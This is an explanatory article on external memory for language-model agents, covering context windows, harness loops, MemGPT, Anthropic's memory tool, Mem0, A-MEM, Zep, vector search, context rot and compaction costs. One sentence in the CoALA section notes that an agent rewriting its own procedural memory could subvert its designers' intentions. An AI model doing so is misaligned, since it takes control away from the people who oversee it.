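# External memory and self-managed context in language-model agents

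## What is external memory for a language-model agent?

External memory for a language-model agent is information that the agent stores outside the model and can read back later, usually in text files, databases or logs of earlier work. A language model is a program that predicts text. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, such as a command line or web search, so it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Agents need external memory because a model can use only the text it receives in a given call, and by default nothing from that call stays in the model afterwards. External memory designs draw on older artificial intelligence programs, which separated a small workspace from long-term stores, and borrow much of their vocabulary from psychology.

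### Tokens, weights and the context window

A language model works on tokens, which are integers that index into a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. The model computes P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. The numbers that determine these probabilities are the model's weights, and large models have billions of them. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use, such as answering questions, does not change them.

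The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can use in one call. It covers both input and output (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*), so a long input leaves less room for the answer. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, contrasts the window with the much larger body of text used in training. A model can discuss the French Revolution because training on books shaped its weights, but it can discuss a user's private file only if the file's text is in the window.

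If a user gives her name in one call and the next call contains only a question asking for it, the model cannot answer. Chat applications hide this by resending the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer by default sends the full history with every request. The developer may also write the model's earlier replies by hand, and the model continues from the invented conversation. Anthropic also offers a test version of threads, which hold the conversation on its servers. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

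### One turn of an agent loop

A program called the harness does this resending for an agent. It assembles the model's input, runs the tools and stores the data. Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the harness of Codex, the company's coding agent, using the example of a user who asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

The harness first assembles an input: general instructions, tool definitions, the agent's permissions, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and finally the user's request. The model then generates either a reply to the user or a tool call. Here it calls a tool to run a command that prints the README. The call is only structured text that names a tool and its arguments, so the harness runs the command, appends the call and its result to the input, and sends the whole sequence back to the model. With the README now in its window,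 the model can request an edit. The cycle continues until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call, which ends the turn. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and the next turn starts with all of them in the input.

This arrangement resends a great deal of text. If each cycle adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call carries 100,000 tokens and the hundred calls together carry about five million. Providers reduce the computation with prompt caching, which reuses earlier results for the part of an input that exactly matches the start of a previous one. Bolin explains that cache hits make the computation needed to run the model grow linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically. Caching also gives designers a reason to add text at the end and leave earlier text unchanged. It does not let the model use anything that is missing from the input.

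Stored notes can enter this loop at two points. The harness can add them to the opening instructions before the first call, or the model can request them midway, as it requested the README. Similarly, the model can request that a note be written to a file, or the harness can save something by rule when the turn ends. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions. The developer's application executes these operations, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's page, so the developer decides where the files are stored.

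Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the loop as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the agent receives an input x, such as a user's message or a tool result. The function R reads relevant information from the memory M, and the policy π, normally the language model, combines it with the input and the current goals g to produce an action a. The function U then updates the memory using the input, the action, the environment's response o and any reward signal r. In a well-designed system, U appends new entries and also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes. The two equations are coupled because actions determine what enters the memory and the memory shapes later actions, so one bad entry can cause errors in many later steps.

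Agents don't have to read and write memory at every step. Hu, Liu and colleagues point out in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) that some systems retrieve only once, at the start of a task, while others do so continuously. On their account, short-term and long-term memory can share one store and differ only in when the agent reads and writes it.

### The model as controller

When designers say that a model controls its own memory, they mean that its output at each step can be a request to edit a file, a request to search old notes or a message to the user. The model generates all of these in the same way, and the harness carries out whichever one appears. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023), usually known as CoALA, gave this idea its standard form. It divides an agent's actions into external ones, which affect the outside world, and internal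 ones, which affect its memory. The three internal actions are retrieval, which reads from long-term memory; reasoning, which updates the current workspace; and learning, which writes to long-term memory.

In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model does not choose whether to search, and the search happens even when the question doesn't require it. In the original version, from 2020, a program finds Wikipedia passages related to the user's question and adds them to the input, and the model then writes an answer. The program finds the passages by comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Sumers and colleagues describe the procedure as a fixed sequence in which a question Q becomes Q plus an observation O, and then Q plus O plus an answer A.

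The difference matters when the user's question is a poor search query. Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" The useful record is a crash log from two sessions ago, but the record most similar to those words may be a different one. A model that issues its own searches can rephrase the query, inspect the results and search again, or skip the search. It is also less predictable. Fixed rules, such as "summarise every ten exchanges", are easy to debug, whereas a model's own memory operations depend on how well it follows instructions about when to use them. Du counts MemGPT, an early design in which the model moves text between its window and outside storage, among the systems where the model controls its own memory. Developers can also train a model specifically to manage its memory.

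Real products mix the two approaches. According to Anthropic, Claude uses RAG to search a user's past conversations, but the searches appear as tool calls during the conversation. The model's control is also never complete, because the harness determines which tools exist and what the opening input contains. In many of the agents that Sumers and colleagues surveyed in 2023, program code also fixed the order of the reasoning and retrieval steps.

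Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, distinguish RAG from memory on different grounds. They define memory by its life cycle, which includes deciding what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and what to delete. Under this definition, an encyclopaedia index would not count as memory if nobody updated it, even if the model could search it at will.

### Working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory

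CoALA divides an agent's memory into four kinds, following Soar, an older problem-solving architecture that built on psychological theories. A coding agent can have all four.

Working memory holds what the agent needs for its current decision, such as the bug report, the latest test output and the plan. Episodic memory holds records of past experience. Du describes a debugging assistant without such records that returns to a project on Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. A log of Friday's session would be an episodic memory. Semantic memory holds facts, for instance that the project's integration tests need a running database. Procedural memory holds ways of doing things, such as a saved script that starts the database and runs the tests in the right order.

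CoALA's procedural memory also includes the model's weights and the agent's code. Sumers and colleagues consider writing to this memory significantly riskier than adding facts or experiences, because a change can introduce bugs or allow an agent to subvert its designers' intentions.

The psychological terms are convenient, but each carries associations that do not fit. "Working memory" has two meanings in this literature. Anthropic and Du use it for the context window. In CoALA it is a data structure that the harness maintains across calls and uses to compose each input, so it can contain items that the model does not receive in a particular call. "Episodic memory" suggests recollection, but Han and colleagues caution that retrieved episodes are engineered records. The log of Friday's crash may be exact, or it may be a summary that omits the error message, and the model that reads it on Monday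 has the same weights as before the crash. "Procedural memory" in people refers to skills, and patients with amnesia can acquire new motor skills even when they cannot form new memories of facts. An agent's instruction file is closer to a manual, which the model has to read each time.

"Forgetting" may be the most harmful of these analogies. In *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents*, Roynard (2026) criticises the database NornicDB for assigning half-lives of 7 days to episodes, 69 days to facts and 693 days to procedures. A fact such as "the tests need a running database" would retain under 3% of its original strength after a year without use, even if it were still true. Roynard argues that an agent should keep a fact until newer evidence supersedes it, and then link the old version to the new. He also faults CoALA for separating semantic and episodic memory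 without giving them different rules for updating. This criticism is largely fair, although Sumers and colleagues had themselves observed that researchers had paid little attention to modifying and deleting memories. Roynard proposes a four-layer system instead, which he supports mainly with design arguments. He shows that it can be built, but not whether it improves agents' performance.

CoALA counts any write to long-term memory as learning, so an agent that saves a useless note has learned in this sense. Whether a write improves the agent's performance on later tasks has to be tested separately.

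### Three places where information can persist

CoALA's categories describe what information is used for, not where it is stored. The storage location largely determines how long the information lasts and whether anyone can correct it.

| Place | How it changes | How long it lasts | Inspection and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The harness assembles it for each call | One call, unless the harness resends it | Easy: it is the text of the input |
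| External store | The agent, the harness or a person writes to it | Until someone deletes or overwrites it | Easy for text files; harder for large collections of summaries |
| Weights | Training adjusts them | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Difficult: a fact has no entry of its own to edit |

A model's weights affect every call without taking up space in the context window. An external text store has no effect until some of its contents are loaded into the context, so an agent may have the right note stored and still fail because it never retrieved it. However, a developer can read the note, trace its source and delete it. Han and colleagues rate external stores strongest on these points and memory inside the model weakest.

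Some mechanisms don't fit neatly into any one of these places. While processing text, a model keeps intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, class this cache as short-term memory because it is limited by the context window, the available storage or the session. They also survey experimental models that adjust some of their own parameters during use, so training and operation are not fully separate. In the harnesses that OpenAI and Anthropic describe, by contrast, information carries over between sessions only as stored text.

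### Why larger windows have not removed the need for storage

Context windows have grown much larger. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced windows of a million tokens and quoted a customer who reported that raising its agent's context window from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens made the agent use fewer tokens overall. Anthropic chose the testimonial, so it is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because an agent with more room has less need to shorten and reread its own history.

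The size of the window, however, limits only what a model can use in one call. A new session starts without the old conversation, whatever the window's size. A developer could save every transcript and load all of them at the start of each session, but the saved transcripts would be an external store with a very simple retrieval rule. This approach would also stop working fairly soon, because a coding agent that produces 150,000 tokens of commands, file contents and test output a day would fill a million-token window within seven working days. Du judges that longer windows delay the problem without eliminating it, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input's length.

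Even when everything fits in the context window, accuracy tends to fall as the input grows, an effect known as context rot, so Anthropic treats choosing what enters the window as an engineering task. A complete transcript also keeps every outdated statement alongside its correction. If a project changed databases twice last month, the model has to infer from the whole history which one is current, whereas a well-kept note has the answer in one line.

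## How does a model move information in and out of its context window?

A model moves information in and out of its context window mainly by generating function calls, which the harness carries out before it calls the model again. MemGPT, a system that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2023, organized this into several levels of storage, with rules for moving text between them. The developers of three later systems, Mem0, A-MEM and Zep, all compared their work with MemGPT. They kept the division between a small window and a large store, but changed what the store contains, what writes to it and what happens when a fact changes.

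### MemGPT's levels of storage

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) was written when context windows were much smaller than today's. It estimated that GPT-4's window of about 8,000 tokens had room for roughly 140 chat messages after 1,000 tokens of instructions. The paper divided an agent's memory into main context, which is everything in the model's input, and external context, which is everything outside it.

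Main context has three parts, in this order:

- **System instructions** explain the levels of memory and the available functions. The model cannot change them.
- **Working context** is a block of text of fixed size for key facts about the user and about the persona that the agent adopts. The model can change it, but only through function calls.
- **The message queue** contains recent messages, system warnings, function calls and their results. Its first entry is a summary of the messages that have already left the queue.

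External context consists of two databases. Recall storage contains the whole conversation, even if the model never saves anything, because the harness automatically copies every incoming message and model output into it. Archival storage contains texts of any length, such as notes that the model writes or documents that a user uploads.

The model reaches these stores by calling functions. Du names two: core_memory_append, which adds text to the working context, and archival_memory_search. Another, conversation_search, searches past messages. The harness checks each call's arguments, runs the function and returns the result, or an error if, for example, there is no room for the text the model is trying to add. Search results arrive in pages so that one search cannot overflow the window.

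When the context window reaches a first threshold, such as 70% full, the harness inserts a warning so that the model can save what matters. At a second threshold, such as 100%, the harness removes a block of messages equal to perhaps half the window and writes a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. This is an early form of compaction, which means replacing older history with a summary.

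MemGPT calls the model in response to events such as a user's message, a memory warning, a notice that a document has finished uploading, or a timer, which lets the agent run while the user is away. The model can also trigger another call itself by including the flag request_heartbeat=true in a function call. The harness then adds the function's result to the queue and calls the model again immediately. Without the flag, the harness waits for the next event. The model needs this chaining to search, read the results and search again before it replies.

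### A fact leaves the window and comes back

Suppose MemGPT runs on GPT-4 with an 8,192-token window, the instructions and working context take up 1,000 tokens, and messages average 50 tokens. On 10 March a user writes, "My sister Ana lives in Porto." The harness adds the message to the queue and copies it to recall storage.

After about 95 messages, the input passes 5,734 tokens, or 70% of the window, and the harness inserts its warning. The model records the user's job and nut allergy in the working context, but not Ana's city. At about 144 messages, the window is full. The harness removes about 80 messages, including the one about Ana, and the new summary includes only that the user talked about her family.

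On 2 October the user writes, "I'm visiting Ana next week. What should I pack?" The window doesn't include where Ana lives, so the model generates a call to conversation_search with the query "Ana" and the heartbeat flag. The harness finds the March message, adds it to the end of the queue and calls the model again. The model then saves "Ana, the user's sister, lives in Porto" in the working context, again with the flag, and on the next call it replies with advice for Porto in October.

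The user answers that Ana moved to Leeds in June. The model calls a function that replaces "Porto" with "Leeds" in the working context, and then revises its advice. Later inputs contain the right city, but the March message and the correction are both still in recall storage. If the model later deletes the line about Ana to make room, a search for her name can return both cities, and the model will have to work out which one is current.

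### What the MemGPT experiments measured

Packer and colleagues first tested MemGPT on conversation, using an existing collection of chats in which people played fixed personas over five sessions of about a dozen messages each. For every chat, a separate language model wrote one question that only someone who had taken part in the conversation could answer, such as where the two speakers had lunch after surfing. The baseline models received a summary of the five sessions, while MemGPT could search the full transcript. Another language model judged whether each answer agreed with the reference answer.

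| Underlying model | With a summary | With MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

These gains are large, but they come from comparing a searchable transcript with a lossy summary. The experiment did not test whether MemGPT helps with conversations too long for the window, because sixty messages of 50 tokens come to 3,000 tokens, which would have fitted in GPT-4's window. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, later gave the whole conversation to a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 94.4% of the questions correctly. Given summaries of the sessions instead, it still answered 78.6% correctly, so the original baseline seems to have been weak. Rasmussen and colleagues sell a competing product, but this comparison does little to promote it, since their system scored only 0.4 points higher than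 the model given the full conversation.

The instructions also differed. Packer and colleagues told the baseline models to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked the information, but told MemGPT to give its best guess. This favours MemGPT, though lucky guesses are unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 60 points on questions with such specific answers.

In a second conversation test, MemGPT wrote an opening message for a new session, and Packer and colleagues measured how closely each opener resembled facts in the user's persona. The human-written openers scored 0.800, and MemGPT's scored between 0.830 and 0.868, depending on the model. MemGPT's openers were longer and mentioned more of the persona, which raises the score on this measure. Packer and colleagues did not ask users whether they would prefer a greeting full of remembered facts.

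To test MemGPT on documents, the researchers loaded Wikipedia articles into archival storage and asked 50 factual questions. Baseline models received the top K articles from a similarity search, whereas MemGPT could run the same search repeatedly and request more pages of results. GPT-4's accuracy rose as it received more articles, but fell when the researchers shortened the articles to fit more into its context window. MemGPT's accuracy did not depend on K. In principle it could reach any article in the database, but it often stopped requesting pages before it reached the right one. MemGPT performed much worse with GPT-3.5 because that model was poor at calling functions.

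The last experiment used 140 key-value pairs of random identifiers, in which one pair's value could be another pair's key. To find the final value, a model might have to follow up to four such links. GPT-3.5 scored zero with a single link, and GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo fell to zero by three links. MemGPT with GPT-4 solved the task at every number of links tested. All 140 pairs came to about 8,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-4's window, so the gain came mostly from splitting a hard problem into simple lookups. MemGPT did worse with GPT-4 Turbo, which has a larger window, than with GPT-4, because it stopped looking things up too soon.

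These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Their failures are more instructive, because a model can stop searching too early whatever the size of its context window.

### How far the comparison with virtual memory holds

Packer and colleagues modelled MemGPT on virtual memory, which lets a program use more memory than the machine physically has. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model-Native Computing Architecture* that the operating system divides memory into pages, typically of 4 kilobytes, and keeps a table of where each page is. When a program uses an address whose page is not in physical memory, the machine raises a page fault. The operating system then loads the page from disk, updates the table and resumes the program. Lin and colleagues compare a context window backed by external memory to virtual memory, because both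 have to fit a large amount of data into a small space.

The operating-system analogy describes MemGPT's storage well, but its retrieval much less well. Both systems have a small, expensive space and a large, cheap one, and a manager that moves older material out of the small space when it fills up.

A program that needs a page has its exact address, but the model in the example had to infer that an old message might mention Ana's city and then choose a query that would match that message. If it had chosen "packing for autumn", the search could have returned a conversation about raincoats instead.

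A missed lookup also raises no error. The page table records which pages are absent, so a program cannot read a missing page without triggering a fault. The harness has no such record of what the model needs. If the model had recommended a warm jumper without searching, nothing would have shown the harness or the user that a relevant message existed. The harness also cannot distinguish a search that returns the wrong message from one that returns the right one.

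MemGPT depends on the model to notice warnings, save facts and keep searching, whereas ordinary programs take no part in paging and run correctly without information about which pages are on disk. This dependence is why MemGPT's results varied so much between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The instructions in the document experiment made the task easier by telling the model that the answer would always be in archival storage and that it should keep searching. A personal assistant can't assume that the answer is in storage, because most questions have nothing to do with old messages, and searching exhaustively before each reply would be slow and expensive.

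Designers can reduce the guessing by keeping an index in the window. MemGPT's running summary does this to a limited extent, since a mention of "family news" roughly indicates what a search could find. File-based memory does it more directly.

### Files that the model edits

Anthropic's memory tool gives Claude a directory of files and six commands. The view command lists the directory, with file sizes, or prints a file with line numbers. The create command makes a new file, insert adds text at a given line, str_replace replaces one piece of text with another, rename moves a file, and delete removes it. When a developer turns the tool on, Claude is automatically instructed to view the directory before doing anything else and to record its progress as it works, because the context window might be reset at any moment.

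The model therefore decides what to write, and it finds an item by reading file names and opening the files that look relevant. None of the six commands searches the text of the files, so the model relies on descriptive file names. A name like family.txt is a good clue to where Ana's city is recorded, but if the model has put it in notes2.txt, it may have to open every file. Anthropic offers developers an extra instruction about keeping the directory organised, for cases where Claude clutters it.

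To correct Ana's city, the model uses the str_replace command to replace "Ana lives in Porto" with "Ana lives in Leeds". The command works only if the old text appears in the file word for word and exactly once. If the text appears twice, the command makes no change and returns the line numbers of both copies. This protects against careless edits within one file, but it doesn't correct a second file, such as travel.txt, that also lists Porto as her city. The tool's specification includes no version history, so the old city is lost unless the developer's application keeps a copy.

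A request for a file that does not exist returns an error, which is the closest any of these designs comes to a page fault. But the model gets no warning when the file exists and lacks the fact it needs. If family.txt omits Ana's city, for example, the view command still succeeds.

Anthropic also advises developers to limit how much text one command can return and to consider clearing files that have not been opened for a long time. Clearing those files carries the risk Roynard saw in databases that let old facts fade.

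### Finding text by similarity

A directory listing works for a few dozen files. For thousands of separate facts, most systems use vector search. An embedding model converts each stored text into a vector, and does the same for the query. The system then measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, usually by their cosine similarity:

s(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

Here q is the query's vector and m is the stored text's vector. The dot product q · m multiplies the vectors' corresponding numbers and adds the results, and |q| is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

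Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the method. Suppose the query "Where does Ana live?" has the invented vector (1, 2, 2), whose length is √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3.

| Stored text | Vector | Length | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana lives in Porto" | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| "Ana has moved to Leeds" | (4, 0, 3) | 5 | 10 / (3 × 5) = 0.67 |
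| "The car needs new tyres" | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 / (3 × 3) = 0.33 |

The system returns the k texts with the highest scores. With k = 1, it returns the outdated sentence about Porto, because that sentence is worded more like the question. Similarity scores don't indicate which statement is current. With k = 3, the system also returns the text about tyres. Unless the designer sets a minimum score, a vector search always returns something, so when nothing relevant is stored, it returns an irrelevant result instead of an error message. Du adds that vector stores lose the relations between records. They can find the record most similar to a crash report, but not the change that caused the crash.

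Mem0, A-MEM and Zep all use this kind of search, but they differ in what they store and how they handle the Porto problem.

### Extracted facts in Mem0

Mem0 stores short facts that a language model extracts from conversation. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe a procedure that runs after every exchange between the user and the assistant. The extracting model receives the new exchange, the ten messages before it and a summary of the whole conversation, and it lists any facts worth keeping. For each new fact, the system finds the ten most similar stored facts by vector search. A language model then chooses one of four operations:

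- ADD stores the new fact, if the store contains no equivalent.
- UPDATE adds detail to an existing fact.
- DELETE removes a stored fact that the new one contradicts.
- NOOP leaves the store unchanged.

With Mem0, the model that talks to the user doesn't have to save anything itself. In MemGPT, Ana's city never reached the working context in March because the model didn't save it. Mem0 would have considered the sentence as soon as the user wrote it. However, Mem0 makes additional model calls after every exchange, even when there is nothing worth storing. The extracting model also has to judge what is important before anyone has asked a question.

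If the system has stored "Ana lives in Porto" and the user says that she now lives in Leeds, the operation for this contradiction is DELETE. In the pseudocode that Chhikara and colleagues print, DELETE removes the Porto memory but does not store Leeds, which would need a separate ADD. Even if the system performs both, it can no longer answer where Ana used to live.

The comparison with ten similar facts depends on a search, which can miss a conflicting fact. If "Ana lives in Porto" is not among the ten, or if the model does not notice the conflict, both facts remain. Chhikara and colleagues allow for this by instructing the model that answers questions to prefer the most recent memory when two disagree.

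A second version of Mem0 stores facts as a graph, in which entities such as people and places are nodes and relations such as "lives in" are the links between them. It keeps contradicted relations but marks them as invalid. In test conversations that averaged 26,000 tokens, the extra structure roughly doubled the size of the memory, from about 7,000 tokens for the plain facts to about 14,000 for the graph.

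### Linked notes in A-MEM

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) models its store on the Zettelkasten, a method of writing each idea on its own card and linking the cards. Each note contains the original text of an interaction and the time it took place. A language model adds keywords, tags and a short description of the context. The system then computes a vector from all of this text except the time.

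When a new note arrives, the system finds the most similar existing notes and prompts the language model to choose which of them to link to it. The model can then rewrite the context, keywords and tags of those older notes in light of the new one, a step Xu and colleagues call memory evolution. For example, a note about Ana in Porto tagged "family" might gain the tag "travel" once the user starts planning a visit. A later search about trips would then be more likely to find it, provided the system also recomputes the note's vector.

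A-MEM has no rule for facts that change. The news that Ana has moved to Leeds becomes a new note, probably with a link to the old one. The model may add the move to the old note's description, but it doesn't have to, and the original sentence about Porto stays in place. Xu and colleagues rank notes by cosine similarity alone and typically retrieve ten. The answering model can compare the notes' times if both are retrieved, but it will answer Porto if only the older one is.

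Rewriting older notes is also risky because a mistaken description can overwrite a correct one. The error then affects which searches find the note. The damage is limited because the model can still read the user's original text.

Xu and colleagues' system is more flexible than earlier ones in one respect, because the model can create any link or tag without a predefined list of relations. They contrast this flexibility with the fixed workflows of earlier systems, but their program still runs the same sequence of steps for every note.

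### Facts with dates in Zep

Zep deals with changed facts most thoroughly. It keeps the raw messages, which it calls episodes, and uses a language model to extract entities and facts from them. Each fact becomes a link between two entities. Zep's *Context Graph overview* gives the example "Kendra loves Adidas shoes", in which "loves" links Kendra to the shoes. Each fact is also linked to the episodes it came from, so a developer can check the extraction against the original words. A third layer groups closely connected entities and summarises each group.

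Every fact can have four dates. Two concern the world: when the fact became true and when it stopped being true. The other two concern the database: when the system recorded the fact and when it marked the fact as out of date. Here is how Zep would store Ana's move:

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Marked out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana lives in Porto | 10 March | June | 10 March | 2 October |
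| Ana lives in Leeds | June | – | 2 October | – |

The first date is 10 March because Zep uses the date of the message when a statement is in the present tense and gives no other date. With these entries, the system can give both Ana's current city and her city in April. A developer can also see that the assistant recommended clothes for Porto in August, after Ana had left, because the correction did not reach the database until October.

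Zep uses a language model to compare each new fact with related ones and look for contradictions. If two facts conflict over the same period, Zep always gives priority to the newer one and marks the older one as ending on the date the newer one began. This is a sensible default, but a joke or a slip of the tongue can cause Zep to mark a true fact as ended. Zep keeps the old entry, so someone can restore it.

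Zep combines three searches to find facts. Vector search finds text with a similar meaning, keyword search finds the word "Ana", and graph search starts from an entity and collects whatever is connected to it. Graph search could reach Leeds from the node for Ana even if the question resembled neither sentence. Zep then reorders the results and passes them to the model as text, with the dates when each fact was true.

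*Beyond Dialogue Time*, a 2026 paper on a rival design, criticises Zep for ignoring time during retrieval. The criticism is fair, since the three searches that Rasmussen and colleagues describe rank facts by wording, meaning or position in the graph, not by date. If someone had moved house ten times, ten outdated addresses would compete with the current one for a limited number of places in the search results. The model receives the dates of the facts the search returns, so the problem arises mainly when the current fact is not among them.

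Chhikara and colleagues found that Zep's graph took up more than 600,000 tokens per conversation, over 20 times the length of the conversation. The graph was this large because Zep stored a summary at every node as well as the facts on the links. They also found that searches often failed just after they had added new memories, but worked much better some hours later. Their company competes with Zep, and the measurements date from early 2025, so they may not describe the current product.

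### Choosing between the stores

| Store | Who decides what to write | How the system finds an item | What happens to a changed fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | The harness logs all messages; the agent's model writes notes | The model searches, page by page | The model edits its note; the old message stays in the log |
| Anthropic's memory tool | The agent's model | The model reads file names and opens files | The model replaces the text |
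| Mem0 | A language model that runs after each exchange | Vector search | The system deletes the old fact; the graph version marks it invalid |
| A-MEM | The program makes a note of each interaction; a language model adds tags and links | Vector search | Both notes stay; the model may revise the older one's description |
| Zep | The program stores all messages; a language model extracts facts | Vector, keyword and graph search | The system gives the old fact an end date |

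The right choice depends on what the agent does. A few files are enough for a coding agent that works on one project for a week, and a developer can read and correct them. A customer-service system with thousands of users needs automatic extraction and search because nobody will read its records by hand. Its facts also change often enough to justify recording dates.

Whatever kind of store an agent uses, it helps to keep the original messages, because extraction and note-taking both require guessing which details will matter later, and some guesses will be wrong. MemGPT, A-MEM and Zep keep the user's own words, so a later search can recover a detail that the notes left out.

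## What happens when a long task fills the context window?

A long task fills the context window mostly with tool results, and the agent tends to become less accurate and more expensive well before the window is full. In *Context engineering*, a guide to Anthropic's tools, Isabella He (2026) describes an agent that compares eight review articles on ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. The task takes only five calls to the model, but the input to the last one is 335,279 tokens long, and 96% of it is the articles. The agent has taken notes on every article by then, but the harness still resends all eight articles. A model with a million-token window can finish the task this way, but with a 200,000-token window the agent would have stopped halfway, because the call that carried the last four articles was too large.

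### Context rot

An early test of context rot, Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as their inputs grew, even on simple tasks. Newer models still show the effect. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 fell as inputs grew from 4,000 to 8,000 and then 16,000 tokens, all short by current standards. Accuracy was lowest when the relevant sentence was near the middle of the input.

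*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and measured a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. Three of Meta's Llama 3 models lost more than 25 points. Much of the loss came from invented answers about things the documents never mention. The results include one model that did not get worse, although the paper claims that every model did.

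A longer input usually also contains more text that resembles the answer, so these tests cannot separate the effects of length and content. Liu (2026) separated them in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, using five small open models. Each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. The rest of the input was either neutral filler, such as random words, or sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code. With neutral filler, one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right at least 96% of the time at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With the competing sentences, its accuracy was between 11% and 21%.

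Contradictions caused most of the drop in scores. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 97% to 100% when no other sentence gave the river a code, but 25% to 52% when at least one did.

The arithmetic of attention suggests why. A model scores each part of its input for relevance to the current step and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share that goes to the right sentence is

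a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

where s* is the sentence's score and the sum covers the scores sⱼ of everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right sentence scores 10 and that each of 30,000 filler tokens scores −3. The filler then adds only about 1,500 to a denominator of about 23,500, so the sentence keeps 94% of the attention. A single contradictory sentence that also scores 10 would cut its share to 48%. In Liu's measurements, attention to the right sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far performance dropped, while length explained 2% to 8%.

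These models had at most 3 billion parameters and the task was artificial, so the figures may not carry over to the much larger models that run agents. Length alone also did some harm, as 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered one model's score on general-knowledge questions from 59.1% to 36.0%. Still, contradictions are probably a problem for agents, because their histories contain many near-copies, such as the same file before and after three edits.

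The number of steps in an agent task may matter more than the number of tokens. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the odds of success fell by about 36% each time the number of dependent steps doubled. Padding the context lowered success overall but did not make this decline steeper. Compressing the context made it steeper, and the odds halved with each doubling. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), which tested nine models on repairing web applications, tasks with more dependent repairs were also harder, even among runs with similar context lengths.

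Agents can also quit too early. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, gave four open models difficult search questions. Long before their windows were full, the models began to give up or to submit wrong answers while expressing uncertainty. GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its runs on BrowseComp, a set of web-search questions, in one of these ways. Prompting it to keep searching reduced this only to 57.8%. For histories of the same length, the models generally quit more often when more of the earlier steps were failed attempts.

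A larger context window can help even when an agent has external memory. *EdgeBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks with a million-token window and with a 200,000-token window. Both versions could keep notes and files outside the window. The version with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve.

### What a long history costs

If an agent makes 100 model calls, each call adds 5,000 tokens, and the harness resends the whole history every time, the total input is 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 25.25 million tokens.

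Now suppose the harness compacts the history into a 5,000-token summary after every 20 calls. The first 20 calls use 1.05 million tokens. Each later block of 20 uses 1.15 million, because every call also includes the summary. The four calls that write the summaries add 415,000 input tokens, so the total is about 6.1 million.

Prompt caching changes the bill, because providers charge less for cached tokens. If these cost a tenth of the normal price, the two methods compare as follows:

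| Method | Input tokens | Cost with caching, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Resend everything | 25.25 million | 2.98 million |
| Compact every 20 calls | 6.07 million | 1.07 million |

The discount is illustrative, and the table leaves out the model's output and any charge for writing to the cache. Compaction is still cheaper, but its advantage shrinks from about 4.2 times to 2.8 times.

Caching also makes small edits to old text expensive. Suppose that at call 60 the harness replaces one 5,000-token tool result from call 10 with a short placeholder. The input after that point no longer matches the cache, so the provider must process 245,000 previously cached tokens at full price. This adds the equivalent of about 220,000 full-price tokens to the bill, while the edit saves the equivalent of only 500 on each later call. The agent would need more than 400 further calls to recover the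 cost. It is therefore better to edit rarely and remove a lot of text each time.

*ReFold* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of GitHub's Copilot coding assistant in which only 7.8% of agent sessions triggered compaction, but those sessions used 44.2% of all tokens.

### Truncation and tool-result clearing

Truncation is the simplest remedy. When the history exceeds a limit, the harness drops the oldest messages until the rest fits. This needs no extra model call, but it drops messages regardless of their content. The oldest message is often the user's request, which the agent needs until the end. The agent cannot recover dropped text unless the harness kept a copy or the agent can repeat the step that produced it.

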